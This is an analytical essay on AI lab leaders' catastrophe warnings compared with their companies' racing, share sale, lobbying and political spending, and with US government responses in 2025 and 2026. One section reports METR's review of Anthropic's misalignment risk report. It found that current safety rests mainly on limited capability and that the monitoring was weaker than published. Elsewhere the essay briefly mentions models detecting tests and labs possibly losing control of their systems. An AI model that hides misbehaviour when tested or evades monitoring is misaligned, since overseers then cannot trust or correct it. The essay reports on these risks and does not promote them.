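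Critics can make their case almost entirely from what the leaders concede. Their case is that AI may kill everyone, that nobody yet knows how to reliably prevent it, and that the people at risk have not consented and mostly will never own a share in the companies. If eight billion people face a 10 percent chance of death, the expected toll is 800 million deaths. The writer Cal Newport reacted to Hubinger's post as if Anthropic had threatened to kill billions of people.

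### Amodei's reply

On 13 September Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. The same day, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quoted him as saying, "We need to slow down."

Coxon and Amodei agree more about the danger than about what to do. Coxon was open to a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei had written the day before that pacing did not mean halting training. Coxon also objected to a private company starting the final stage of the race on its own authority. Amodei invited outside evaluators into Anthropic but did not offer to let them stop its work.

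The software blogger paddo (2026) wrote in *I Agree With Jacob* that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That is a little harsh, because Anthropic had paused some training and committed to the evaluators. But paddo was right that Amodei had answered Coxon with much the same reasoning that Coxon had quit over.

### The argument for building anyway

The computer scientist David Krueger gave a Canadian parliamentary committee a more sympathetic account of the lab heads. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he said they were desperate because they were a few years from building something that scared them. He said they wanted somebody to defuse the race but generally did not believe anyone could.

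The labs' defence has three premises:

1. If a careful lab stopped, others would build the same systems anyway.
2. A careful lab at the front makes AI safer, because it can study the strongest models and set standards that others copy.
3. Stopping alone would therefore change little, and would give up that influence.

The first premise is largely true. Several American companies and a growing number of Chinese ones can train very capable models, and none of them would close because Anthropic did. But it also matters when they would succeed. Amodei himself argues that an extra year or two would now be very useful for safety research. If he is right, even a few months' delay would have some value, and he needs to show that Anthropic's departure would not cause one.

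The premise has also helped create the race. Musk co-founded OpenAI partly because he did not trust Google to control AGI. Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and Musk later started xAI as a safer alternative to Google and OpenAI. The founders may have sincerely believed that the existing labs were careless, but every new lab gave the others another competitor to worry about.

Some evidence supports the second premise. In 2025 OpenAI took extra precautions against biological misuse two months after Anthropic did, and in 2026 Altman matched Amodei's promise to outside evaluators within a day. OpenAI might have done both anyway, but when a leading lab accepts a safeguard, it is at least harder for others to call that safeguard impractical.

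Research at the frontier is also hard to replace. Some problems, such as a model recognising that it is being tested, appear only in sufficiently capable models. Bengio wrote that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, which is only slightly more than Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anyone who leaves Anthropic for a non-profit will probably have far less computing power.

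But a lab can be more careful than its rivals and still not be careful enough. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, having the most conscientious company build one first does not help much. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet therefore damages the defence more than his 10 percent estimate does. The defence works only if the careful lab either finds a solution before it builds the dangerous system, or stops and persuades the others to stop too.

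In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton described colleagues who felt trapped. They thought that less conscientious people would take their place if they stopped, and that they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. He wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck.

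A lab has options between these two. It could keep its models at their present level for a while and go on selling them, or let others release new capabilities first and spend what it saves on safety research. It could also promise to stop if named rivals stopped too and outsiders could verify it. Benton thought that just keeping AI progress at its current pace, instead of letting it accelerate, could be a win. He also mentioned the antitrust problem, which is a good reason to ask for a change in the law but does not prevent one company from slowing down on its own.

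Labs have also promised to stop without waiting for others. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders reminded the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that OpenAI had said it would "halt further development" if its models reached a "critical" level of capability before strong safeguards were in place. Sanders believed they had reached that level. He cited a comparison with nuclear weapons by the head of the CIA, which does not show that any model met OpenAI's own definition of "critical". Still, the promise makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that stopping alone is pointless.

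### Does a careful lab raise or lower the risk?

Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 20 percent if a particular lab did not exist. Its safety work removes 4 percentage points. It also makes everyone go faster, because it releases strong models and its rivals hurry to match them, and this adds 6 points. These figures are invented, but the calculation applies to any lab:

risk with the lab = risk without it − reduction from safety work + increase from added speed

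If the risk of catastrophe would be 20 percent without a lab, and the lab's safety work removes 4 points while its added speed contributes 6, the risk becomes 22 percent. The lab has then made the world more dangerous despite doing useful safety work. If its added speed contributed only 3 points, the risk would be 19 percent and the lab would have made the world safer.

Lab leaders have published estimates only of the total risk. Amodei's 25 percent and Musk's figure, which Axios reported as high as 20 percent, are guesses about how things will go with all the companies in the race, including Anthropic. No leader appears to have published an estimate of what the risk would be without their own company, how much the company's safety work reduces the risk, or how much its speed adds. Yet the claim that the world is better off with Anthropic in the race depends on the last two.

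Estimating them would be very hard. Amodei and Hubinger work at the same company, and their estimates of the total risk differ by far more than the 2 points at issue in the example. They are not measuring quite the same thing, though, since Hubinger counts only extinction within ten years and Amodei counts anything that goes really badly. With so much uncertainty, an honest leader could not be confident that the company does more good than harm. A leader whose wealth and life's work depend on the answer is also likely to lean towards the flattering one, as Bengio described doing himself.

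The example also separates two questions that critics often combine, whether founding the lab was a mistake and whether it should stop now. Suppose that 4 of the 6 points of added risk come from things the lab has already done, such as provoking its rivals, and that only 1 of the 4 points of safety benefit is already secure. If the lab closed today, the risk would be 20 − 1 + 4 = 23 percent, compared with 22 percent if it carried on. Closing it would therefore make things slightly worse, even though founding it was a mistake.

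That conclusion would be convenient for Anthropic, but it reverses if the lab's future work adds more speed than expected. If carrying on adds 5 more points instead of 2, the risk rises to 25 percent and closing is better. This possibility matters in practice because AI is now speeding up AI research. Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to internal data. In "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026" (5 November 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR did not convert this estimate into a level of risk, but the estimate is the best public evidence on the speed of a particular lab.

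The same reasoning complicates Bengio's advice. Coxon's work made Anthropic's models more capable, so the company may have slowed slightly when Coxon quit. A lab that loses a safety researcher may lose some protection while hardly slowing down. Bengio's advice would work best if it persuaded people like Coxon, or if so many staff left that the company had to change.

Safety work is also hard to separate from work that speeds up AI development. In 2017 Amodei helped develop a way of training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, as part of research into making AI do what people want. A version of that method later helped turn language models into ChatGPT. The research made models better behaved and also much easier to sell.

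### Selling shares in a dangerous company

The defence is harder to accept when a lab asks the public for money to keep building. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei on 5 October 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares on the stock market. He said he did not understand how Amodei could ask Americans to invest their savings while warning that the product "could ultimately lead to their extinction" (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). Moreno cited Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's estimate and Amodei's 25 percent, and wrote that investors were discussing a valuation of close to $2 trillion.

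Moreno and Coxon noticed the same contradiction, but Coxon wanted the labs to stop racing, while Moreno wanted Amodei to stop alarming people and talk more about how AI could defend the country. If the danger is real, Moreno's solution would leave it unchanged, and investors would be told less about it.

An investor can believe Amodei's warnings and still buy shares in an AI lab. Suppose a share will be worth $100 if AI goes well and nothing if AI kills everyone, and the investor puts the chance of extinction at 25 percent. The average payout is $75, but paying close to $100 could still make sense, because the investor will not be alive to miss the money if everyone dies, and refusing to buy one share does nothing to prevent extinction. The share price will hardly reflect that risk, so the stock market cannot be expected to make a lab careful about it. Investors have much more reason to worry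 about smaller disasters, because survivors can sue.

A stock market listing may also make it harder to slow down. Anthropic's filing of 2 November disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune. A company with commitments that large needs its revenue to grow. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, but the law lets them decide how.

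### What the filing tells investors

Anthropic's prospectus, the part of the filing that describes the company to potential investors, acknowledges existential risks from AI, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*. Stan noted that it also warns about action by the US government. These warnings are legal boilerplate, so they are weak evidence of what executives believe, but they do inform investors of the risks.

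In an amended version of the filing, dated 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is met if the company either observes a large enough speed-up or expects one. Anthropic based its conclusion on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and said it had not relied on what it had observed from current models.

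This statement is about the company's own work and is awkward to tell possible buyers. Amodei had given the same acceleration as a reason to slow down. The statement may also be too cautious about the present, since METR had reported five days earlier that most of the speed-up it found probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

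Anthropic still says far more about catastrophe than large companies usually do. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined public documents from the world's 100 largest companies by market value and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They used language models to find passages about 24 kinds of AI risk, and people checked each classification. They estimated that 62 percent of the 1,000 largest companies had not publicly acknowledged any AI risk. Among the top 100, the share was 32 percent.

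Companies that did mention risks mostly named familiar ones, such as discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy. Among the sampled companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination, but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment. Almost no company mentioned the danger Coxon resigned over, racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety, which a panel of 272 experts had ranked among the most severe.

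The study covers only publicly traded companies, so it leaves out Anthropic and OpenAI. It also measures whether companies acknowledge risks, not whether they manage them. Still, the results suggest that more letters like Moreno's would lead companies to say less about AI's dangers. Most large companies already say little or nothing about those dangers, and nobody asks them to justify selling shares despite the risks.

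### METR's check on a reassurance

Companies also publish reassurances, which need checking at least as much as their warnings. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR published its assessment of that claim on 20 October in "Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report".

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. It thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Based partly on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought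 the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

This finding poses a problem for the argument that a careful lab makes AI safer. If the models are safe mostly because their capabilities are limited, they will become less safe as Anthropic makes them more capable, unless its safeguards improve at least as quickly. The finding is also consistent with Hubinger's two statements, that current models pose little risk and that AI has a greater than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade.

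Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR see material it had kept from the public and then publish criticism shortly before a planned share sale. Few companies would volunteer for that. METR is not entirely independent of Anthropic, since Benton was about to join METR when he wrote about leaving Anthropic, but its conclusions did not favour the company.

Benton made the move mainly because a lab could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. METR could examine the withheld examples only because Anthropic allowed it to, and as of December 2026 no federal law requires any lab to allow such access.

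## Lobbying and political spending compared with public statements

Lab leaders have had several chances to help pass laws that would bind their own companies. It is easy to favour regulation in general, but once a bill specifies duties and fines, a company has to decide whether to support them, and it often states its position in a letter.

A leader can oppose a badly written bill without being a hypocrite. Better tests of consistency are whether the objection fits what the leader had already asked for and whether the company later backed a version without the flaw.

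### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts heavy duties, such as human oversight, on AI it classes as "high risk". In 2022, while the Act was still a draft, European officials were considering whether to put general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 in that class automatically. Three OpenAI employees met officials in Brussels that June, and in September the company sent a seven-page white paper. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed the meeting and the white paper, using documents that Time magazine had obtained through freedom of information requests.

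OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself but could have high-risk uses. It asked officials to drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images could pass for a person's work, and said that labelling AI-generated content would be enough. It wanted exemptions for minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting a job description. It also wanted developers to be able to update a system for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment. That last request is sensible, because developers should fix dangerous faults quickly.

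OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave developers of large general models a shorter list of duties. The final 2024 law did require developers of the most powerful models to test them for systemic risks and report serious incidents. In July 2025, OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for meeting those duties, but Meta refused to sign it.

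Perrigo contrasted the lobbying with Altman's calls for global regulation during his tour of world capitals in spring 2023. The contrast is a little unfair, because Altman's Senate testimony was consistent with the white paper OpenAI had sent eight months earlier. He told the senators that he wanted licences for much stronger systems than those on sale. His remark to reporters in London later that May is harder to excuse. He said OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he had just asked Congress for a licensing agency. He soon withdrew the threat.

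### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to State Senator Scott Wiener, who had introduced the bill, that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle the risks of frontier models. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised a single provision, and that the bill mostly asked large labs to do the testing they had already promised. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel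 Kokotajlo and William Saunders, complained that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had repeatedly called for regulation but was opposing it now that a real bill existed.

Kwon's argument for federal regulation was consistent with Altman's 2023 call for a national agency, but it looks weaker given Altman's 2025 testimony against federal approvals. OpenAI had opposed a state law on the grounds that regulation was a federal responsibility, then asked the federal government to do much less than Altman had proposed in 2023.

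In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it could support SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, only with amendments. It asked Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced the bill, to drop a planned state agency for frontier models and sharply limit the state's power to penalise developers before any harm had happened. Wiener accepted many of the changes. On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this.

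In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic asked California to give up much of its power to act before harm occurs. That is awkward for the company because Amodei asked in 2026 for just such a power, to block dangerous releases. He explains that nobody knew enough in 2024 to write detailed rules. That is a fair reason to avoid a long list of required tests, but a weaker one for making the state wait until people are hurt.

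Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. Musk supported it but called the decision "a tough call". Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were.

### The moratorium on state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The bill would have preempted (overridden) those laws without setting federal AI rules to replace them.

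OpenAI had already made a similar request to the White House in March 2025, proposing that developers who voluntarily worked with the federal government get relief from state AI laws. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to adopt the moratorium.

Amodei argued against the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the New York Times on 5 June. He called it "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology that might change the world within two years, and warned that the country could end up with neither state rules nor a national policy. He proposed a federal law requiring frontier developers to publish how they test for and reduce serious risks, and wrote that this law could then replace state laws. Anthropic took a similar position in February 2026, when it opposed preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger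 safeguards".

The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, and a second attempt failed later that year. Amodei's article was probably not decisive, since governors and legislators from both parties had objected. It is still evidence about him, because he publicly opposed a measure that the White House favoured and that would have spared his own company from state regulation.

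### SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

After the veto, Wiener introduced SB 53, a milder transparency bill without the outside audits that SB 1047 would have required. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, and Newsom signed it three weeks later.

OpenAI did not endorse it. In August the company asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with the federal government. This would have spared companies some duplicate paperwork but also let a voluntary agreement substitute for a state law.

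*Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small advocacy group that supported SB 53, accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine the bill and of using its lawsuit with Musk as a pretext to target critics. OpenAI had subpoenaed Calvin for documents, including his communications about the bill. Kwon answered that Encode had intervened in the Musk case and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group. That might justify asking about Encode's funding, but it doesn't seem to explain why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about the bill.

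New York's RAISE Act also began as a stronger bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That month, Jack Clark of Anthropic complained that the bill's fines could hit smaller companies for minor violations, although it applied only to large developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic then both welcomed it and called for a federal law.

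The law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), in "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI", describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists SB 315, SB 53 and RAISE among the laws Anthropic supported and helped to pass. Clark's complaints cast some doubt on that claim in the case of RAISE.

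### The Senate Commerce talks

By September 2026, members of the Senate Commerce Committee from both parties were negotiating a federal standard, including whether it should override state laws. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported on 14 September that OpenAI was the most supportive of these talks. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were sceptical and said the negotiations risked letting the industry police itself.

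Two days earlier, Altman and Amodei had both called for pacing frontier AI development and promised to admit independent evaluators. Carson (2026), in *The people building the most powerful AI*, welcomed the promise but asked whether oversight of such powerful systems should depend on voluntary commitments. He wanted a law requiring developers to report incidents during internal testing and guaranteeing auditors access. Carson is a party to the dispute because he co-founded Public First Action, the advocacy group that Anthropic has given money to.

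A company may want a weak federal law because it prefers one set of rules to fifty, or because it wants to get rid of the stronger state laws. OpenAI could show that it mainly wants uniform rules by supporting a federal standard at least as demanding as Illinois's. As of December 2026, Congress has not passed a federal standard, so nobody can yet judge the companies by a final text.

### What the companies spend on lobbyists

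Companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic barely appeared in these reports in 2023.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $260,000 | $280,000 |
| 2024 | $1.76 million | $720,000 |
| 2025 | A little over $1.1 million in the first half | $3.1 million in the full year |
| First half of 2026 | $2.22 million | $3.53 million |

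The 2026 figures are from the Financial Times, as reported in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, and Anthropic's 2025 total is from Quartz (2026). Counts differ slightly between sources. For example, the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives Anthropic's 2023 spending as $210,000.

Lobbying spending kept rising in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

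The older technology companies still spend far more. Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026), about twice what Anthropic spent in six months. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that in 2025 Amazon spent $17.89 million, Alphabet $13.10 million and Microsoft $9.36 million. These companies also lobby on taxes, privacy and much else, so their totals are a poor measure of their lobbying on AI safety.

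Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Alphabet had 88 and Meta had 86.

Companies pay lobbyists whether they want stricter tests or oppose them. The rapid growth in Anthropic's lobbying spending, which critics sometimes cite as evidence of capture, therefore does not show what the company asked for.

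### Leading the Future and Public First

Two networks of super PACs spent much larger sums on AI in the 2026 elections. A super PAC is a committee that can raise unlimited money to support or oppose candidates but cannot give them money or coordinate its spending with them.

The political network Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Politicians usually call this a "national framework", a phrase NOTUS describes as an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page on a tracker run by the writer Molly White, puts the network's fundraising at $80.8 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, half in August 2025 and half in February 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million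 in September 2025.

The Brockmans gave that money themselves, so it was not an OpenAI donation, but it was about eleven times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. According to Goldman, people also consider Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, a force behind the network. OpenAI welcomed the RAISE Act in December 2025 while a committee funded by its president was campaigning against the Act's author, and a legislator could reasonably wonder which of them to believe.

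Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Its parent is Public First Action, a non-profit that does not have to name its donors and cannot make elections its main activity. In June 2026 the group said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 but barred the group from using it to influence federal elections. Reuters, in *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026), and other outlets reported the gift as money to back candidates. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* recounts that Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Until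 then, the mistake had made Public First look richer than it was.

In July Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million and stated the restriction openly. The restriction matters less than it seems, because a group that receives $40 million for public education can save its other donors' money for elections. It can also run advertisements that come close to campaigning, such as one that told voters New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked them to call him about AI safeguards.

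Anthropic's staff have paid for political campaigning. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $1 million from Amodei in May 2026 and another $2.15 million from five of his employees, including the safety researcher Jan Leike. Anthropic has also formed a conventional political action committee, AnthroPAC, which can give directly to candidates. Employees fund it with contributions of up to $5,000 each a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

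Anthropic took in $40 million about every five hours in the third quarter of 2026, so a gift of that size was a small expense for the company. The gift is better evidence of which laws Anthropic wants than of how frightened its executives are.

### What the money bought in 2026

Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that Leading the Future won several primaries in Texas and North Carolina in March, while Public First had mixed results. But most of Leading the Future's winning candidates had a good chance of winning anyway.

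The biggest fight was in New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing him. Public First's committees spent $13.2 million supporting him, by Citation Needed's count, and Fortune (2026) put the total from all pro-safety groups at $19 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who told both AI companies on election night that he would not take his cues from either of them.

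Leading the Future spent $8.2 million to defeat a supporter of AI regulation, but the winner, Lasher, also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. OpenAI's April white paper had called for audits and incident reports, and Calvin had already complained that the company's executives were "attacking politicians pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing".

Both networks became more cautious after that. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other such race. Two of its committees spent $4.8 million to support the Republican candidate, Darline Graham, who lost. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a Fortune tally showing that most Republicans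 backed by either network in the closest races also lost.

Leading the Future's high win rate is misleading because a committee can give small amounts to many candidates who are certain to win, and then claim their victories. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains this using the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs. The main crypto network said it had won about 92 percent of its races, but it won only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White found the same pattern in AI spending, with most of the money in competitive races going to losing candidates.

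AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million in total. According to Stan, Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He may be right about elections, but the money can still influence legislators who won. A member of Congress who saw $8.2 million spent on advertisements against Bores may hesitate to sponsor a similar bill.

### What the filings leave out

American lobbying reports list subjects, amounts and the offices contacted, but not what lobbyists asked for or which side of a bill they took. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards in the second quarter of 2026, and met members of both chambers and White House officials. Time could reconstruct OpenAI's European lobbying only because the Commission keeps records of such meetings and has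 to release many of them on request. The American freedom of information law does not cover Congress, so the Commerce talks may never produce a similar set of documents.

Companies also lobby through trade associations. In 2025 the head of the trade association INCOMPAS championed the moratorium on behalf of members that included Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google. A company can stay silent on an unpopular proposal while its association argues for it, but companies can also disagree with their associations, so membership alone is weak evidence of a company's position.

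Election filings also have gaps. Super PACs must report large advertising purchases within a day or two but name their donors only periodically. As of October, Public First's committees had reported spending $23.3 million but raising only $12.9 million. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's findings. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

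Even a public endorsement can mislead, because a company may support a mild bill to head off a stricter one. SB 53 required little change from Anthropic, which already published a safety plan. A company with this motive would be expected to stop once the mild law passed, or to ask Congress to override the states. Anthropic backed audits in Illinois and then asked for a federal power to block releases, which makes the motive less likely in its case. OpenAI accepted the milder laws and then supported talks that could lead to a federal override of them, which fits the motive better but does not prove it.

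### The companies compared

| Company | What its leader said in public | What the company did about bills |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman asked for licences in 2023 and opposed required approvals in 2025 | Sought narrower EU rules; opposed SB 1047; did not endorse SB 53; welcomed the final RAISE Act; supported the Senate Commerce talks |
| Anthropic | Amodei asked for compulsory tests in 2023, disclosure in 2025 and a power to block releases in 2026 | Sought weaker enforcement in SB 1047, then cautiously favoured it; opposed the moratorium; backed SB 53, RAISE and SB 315; doubted the Commerce talks |
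| Google DeepMind | Hassabis proposed tests that would become compulsory | Google sought lighter EU duties, opposed SB 1047 and signed the EU code |
| Meta | Zuckerberg argued for wide access to superintelligence | Opposed SB 1047; refused to sign the EU code |
| xAI | Musk warned of catastrophe and called for a pause | Musk supported SB 1047; xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU code |

Meta is the lab least open to a charge of hypocrisy, because its lobbying matches its public statements. Zuckerberg has never asked for licences, and his company has openly opposed strict rules. It has set aside $65 million to elect state officials friendly to AI, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

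Hassabis is harder to judge, because he runs one part of a very large company and Google's lobbyists report to someone else. Google opposed SB 1047 two years before Hassabis proposed his standards body, and has not yet had to take a position on a bill that would create one. Musk supported SB 1047 even though it would have applied to xAI, which counts in his favour, but he did so in a social media post, which costs much less than a lobbying campaign.

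Anthropic's conduct matches its leader's words better than any other large lab's does. It opposed a moratorium that would have spared it regulation, and it paid for a campaign for stricter laws while its main rivals wanted lighter ones. This is hard to reconcile with the view that Amodei's warnings are only talk. It is weaker evidence against Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, because a company trying to capture its regulator would also lobby for rules. The terms of the bills are better evidence, and the three state laws Anthropic backed mostly leave small developers alone.

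OpenAI has the largest gap between its public statements and its conduct, although its critics overstate it. It signed the European code, welcomed the final RAISE Act and proposed audits in its own white paper. It has been willing to disclose its safety practices and let outsiders test its models. But since 2023 it has not publicly backed a bill that would let a government stop it from releasing a model, a power Altman asked the Senate for.

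## How lawmakers and regulators have responded

In June 2026 the US government used export rules to force two of Anthropic's models off the market. Congress had never created a specific power to do this, although Altman had asked the Senate for one in 2023 and Amodei was asking for one in June 2026. Governments have taken many steps on AI since 2025, and some resemble what the lab leaders wanted. It is harder to show that the leaders caused them, because security incidents and party politics were also influencing governments.

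### Outpacing China

President Trump repealed many of Joe Biden's AI rules within hours of returning to office in January 2025. By the time Altman testified that May, the tone in Congress had shifted towards "scant, if any, regulation" (Axios, 2025). The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, said the discussion had moved from restraining AI to expanding it.

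Senator Ted Cruz stated the new approach most clearly. After the hearing he said that losing the AI race to China would be "catastrophic", according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. He argued that Bill Clinton and Congress regulated the internet lightly in the 1990s while Europe regulated it heavily, and that the American economy then grew from about the same size as Europe's to 50 percent larger. Cruz gave part of the credit to shale gas, so even by his own account the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of internet rules. He planned a bill to create a "regulatory sandbox", which would let companies try out products with some rules suspended.

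Cruz knew about the warnings. He had asked Musk on his podcast about killer robots annihilating humanity, and Musk had put the chance at 20 percent within a decade. Cruz said that if such robots were coming, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese". His remark is a flippant version of the labs' own argument that if somebody will build a dangerous technology anyway, the danger is a reason to build it first.

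Many Democrats also wanted to go faster. In remarks the Senate Commerce Committee published, Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, said of the companies, "Let's allow these people to do what they do best."

Party politics best explains this turn against regulation, since Trump's repeal came more than three months before the hearing. The executives' testimony then added support for it. Senator Cruz said one of the most consequential pieces of testimony was that all four witnesses thought heavy European-style rules would be disastrous.

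### Claude Mythos and the June executive order

The administration's attitude began to change in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos could find security flaws in much of the world's software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing head of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with Wall Street chief executives (O'Brien, 2026). Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security. Gary Marcus had made much the same proposal to the Senate three years earlier.

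Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May, with technology executives in the Oval Office. The draft would have given the government access to new AI models for 90 days. He cancelled the signing hours beforehand, telling reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Lawfare cites reports that phone calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders had stopped the signing. The version Trump signed on 2 June, without a ceremony, allowed access for up to 30 days.

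The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text, which sets up a voluntary process:

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of how capable AI models are at cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
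4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

That part of the order states that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing or clearance. The process covers cyberattacks but not the other three dangers Amodei wanted outsiders to test for, which include biological weapons and loss of control.

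Mythos is the most likely cause of the order. The timing fits, and the White House described the process as a way for labs to share "cutting-edge cyber models". Anthropic's advocacy deserves some of the credit, because the government learned of the danger largely from the company. But a list of real software flaws seems to have persuaded officials. Amodei's January essay had described far worse dangers without prompting an order like this one. Objections from Sacks and others then shaped the terms.

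Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute worried about how much discretion the order gave the NSA's director. He thought a government could use the process against companies it was in dispute with, and gave Anthropic as an example.

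### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

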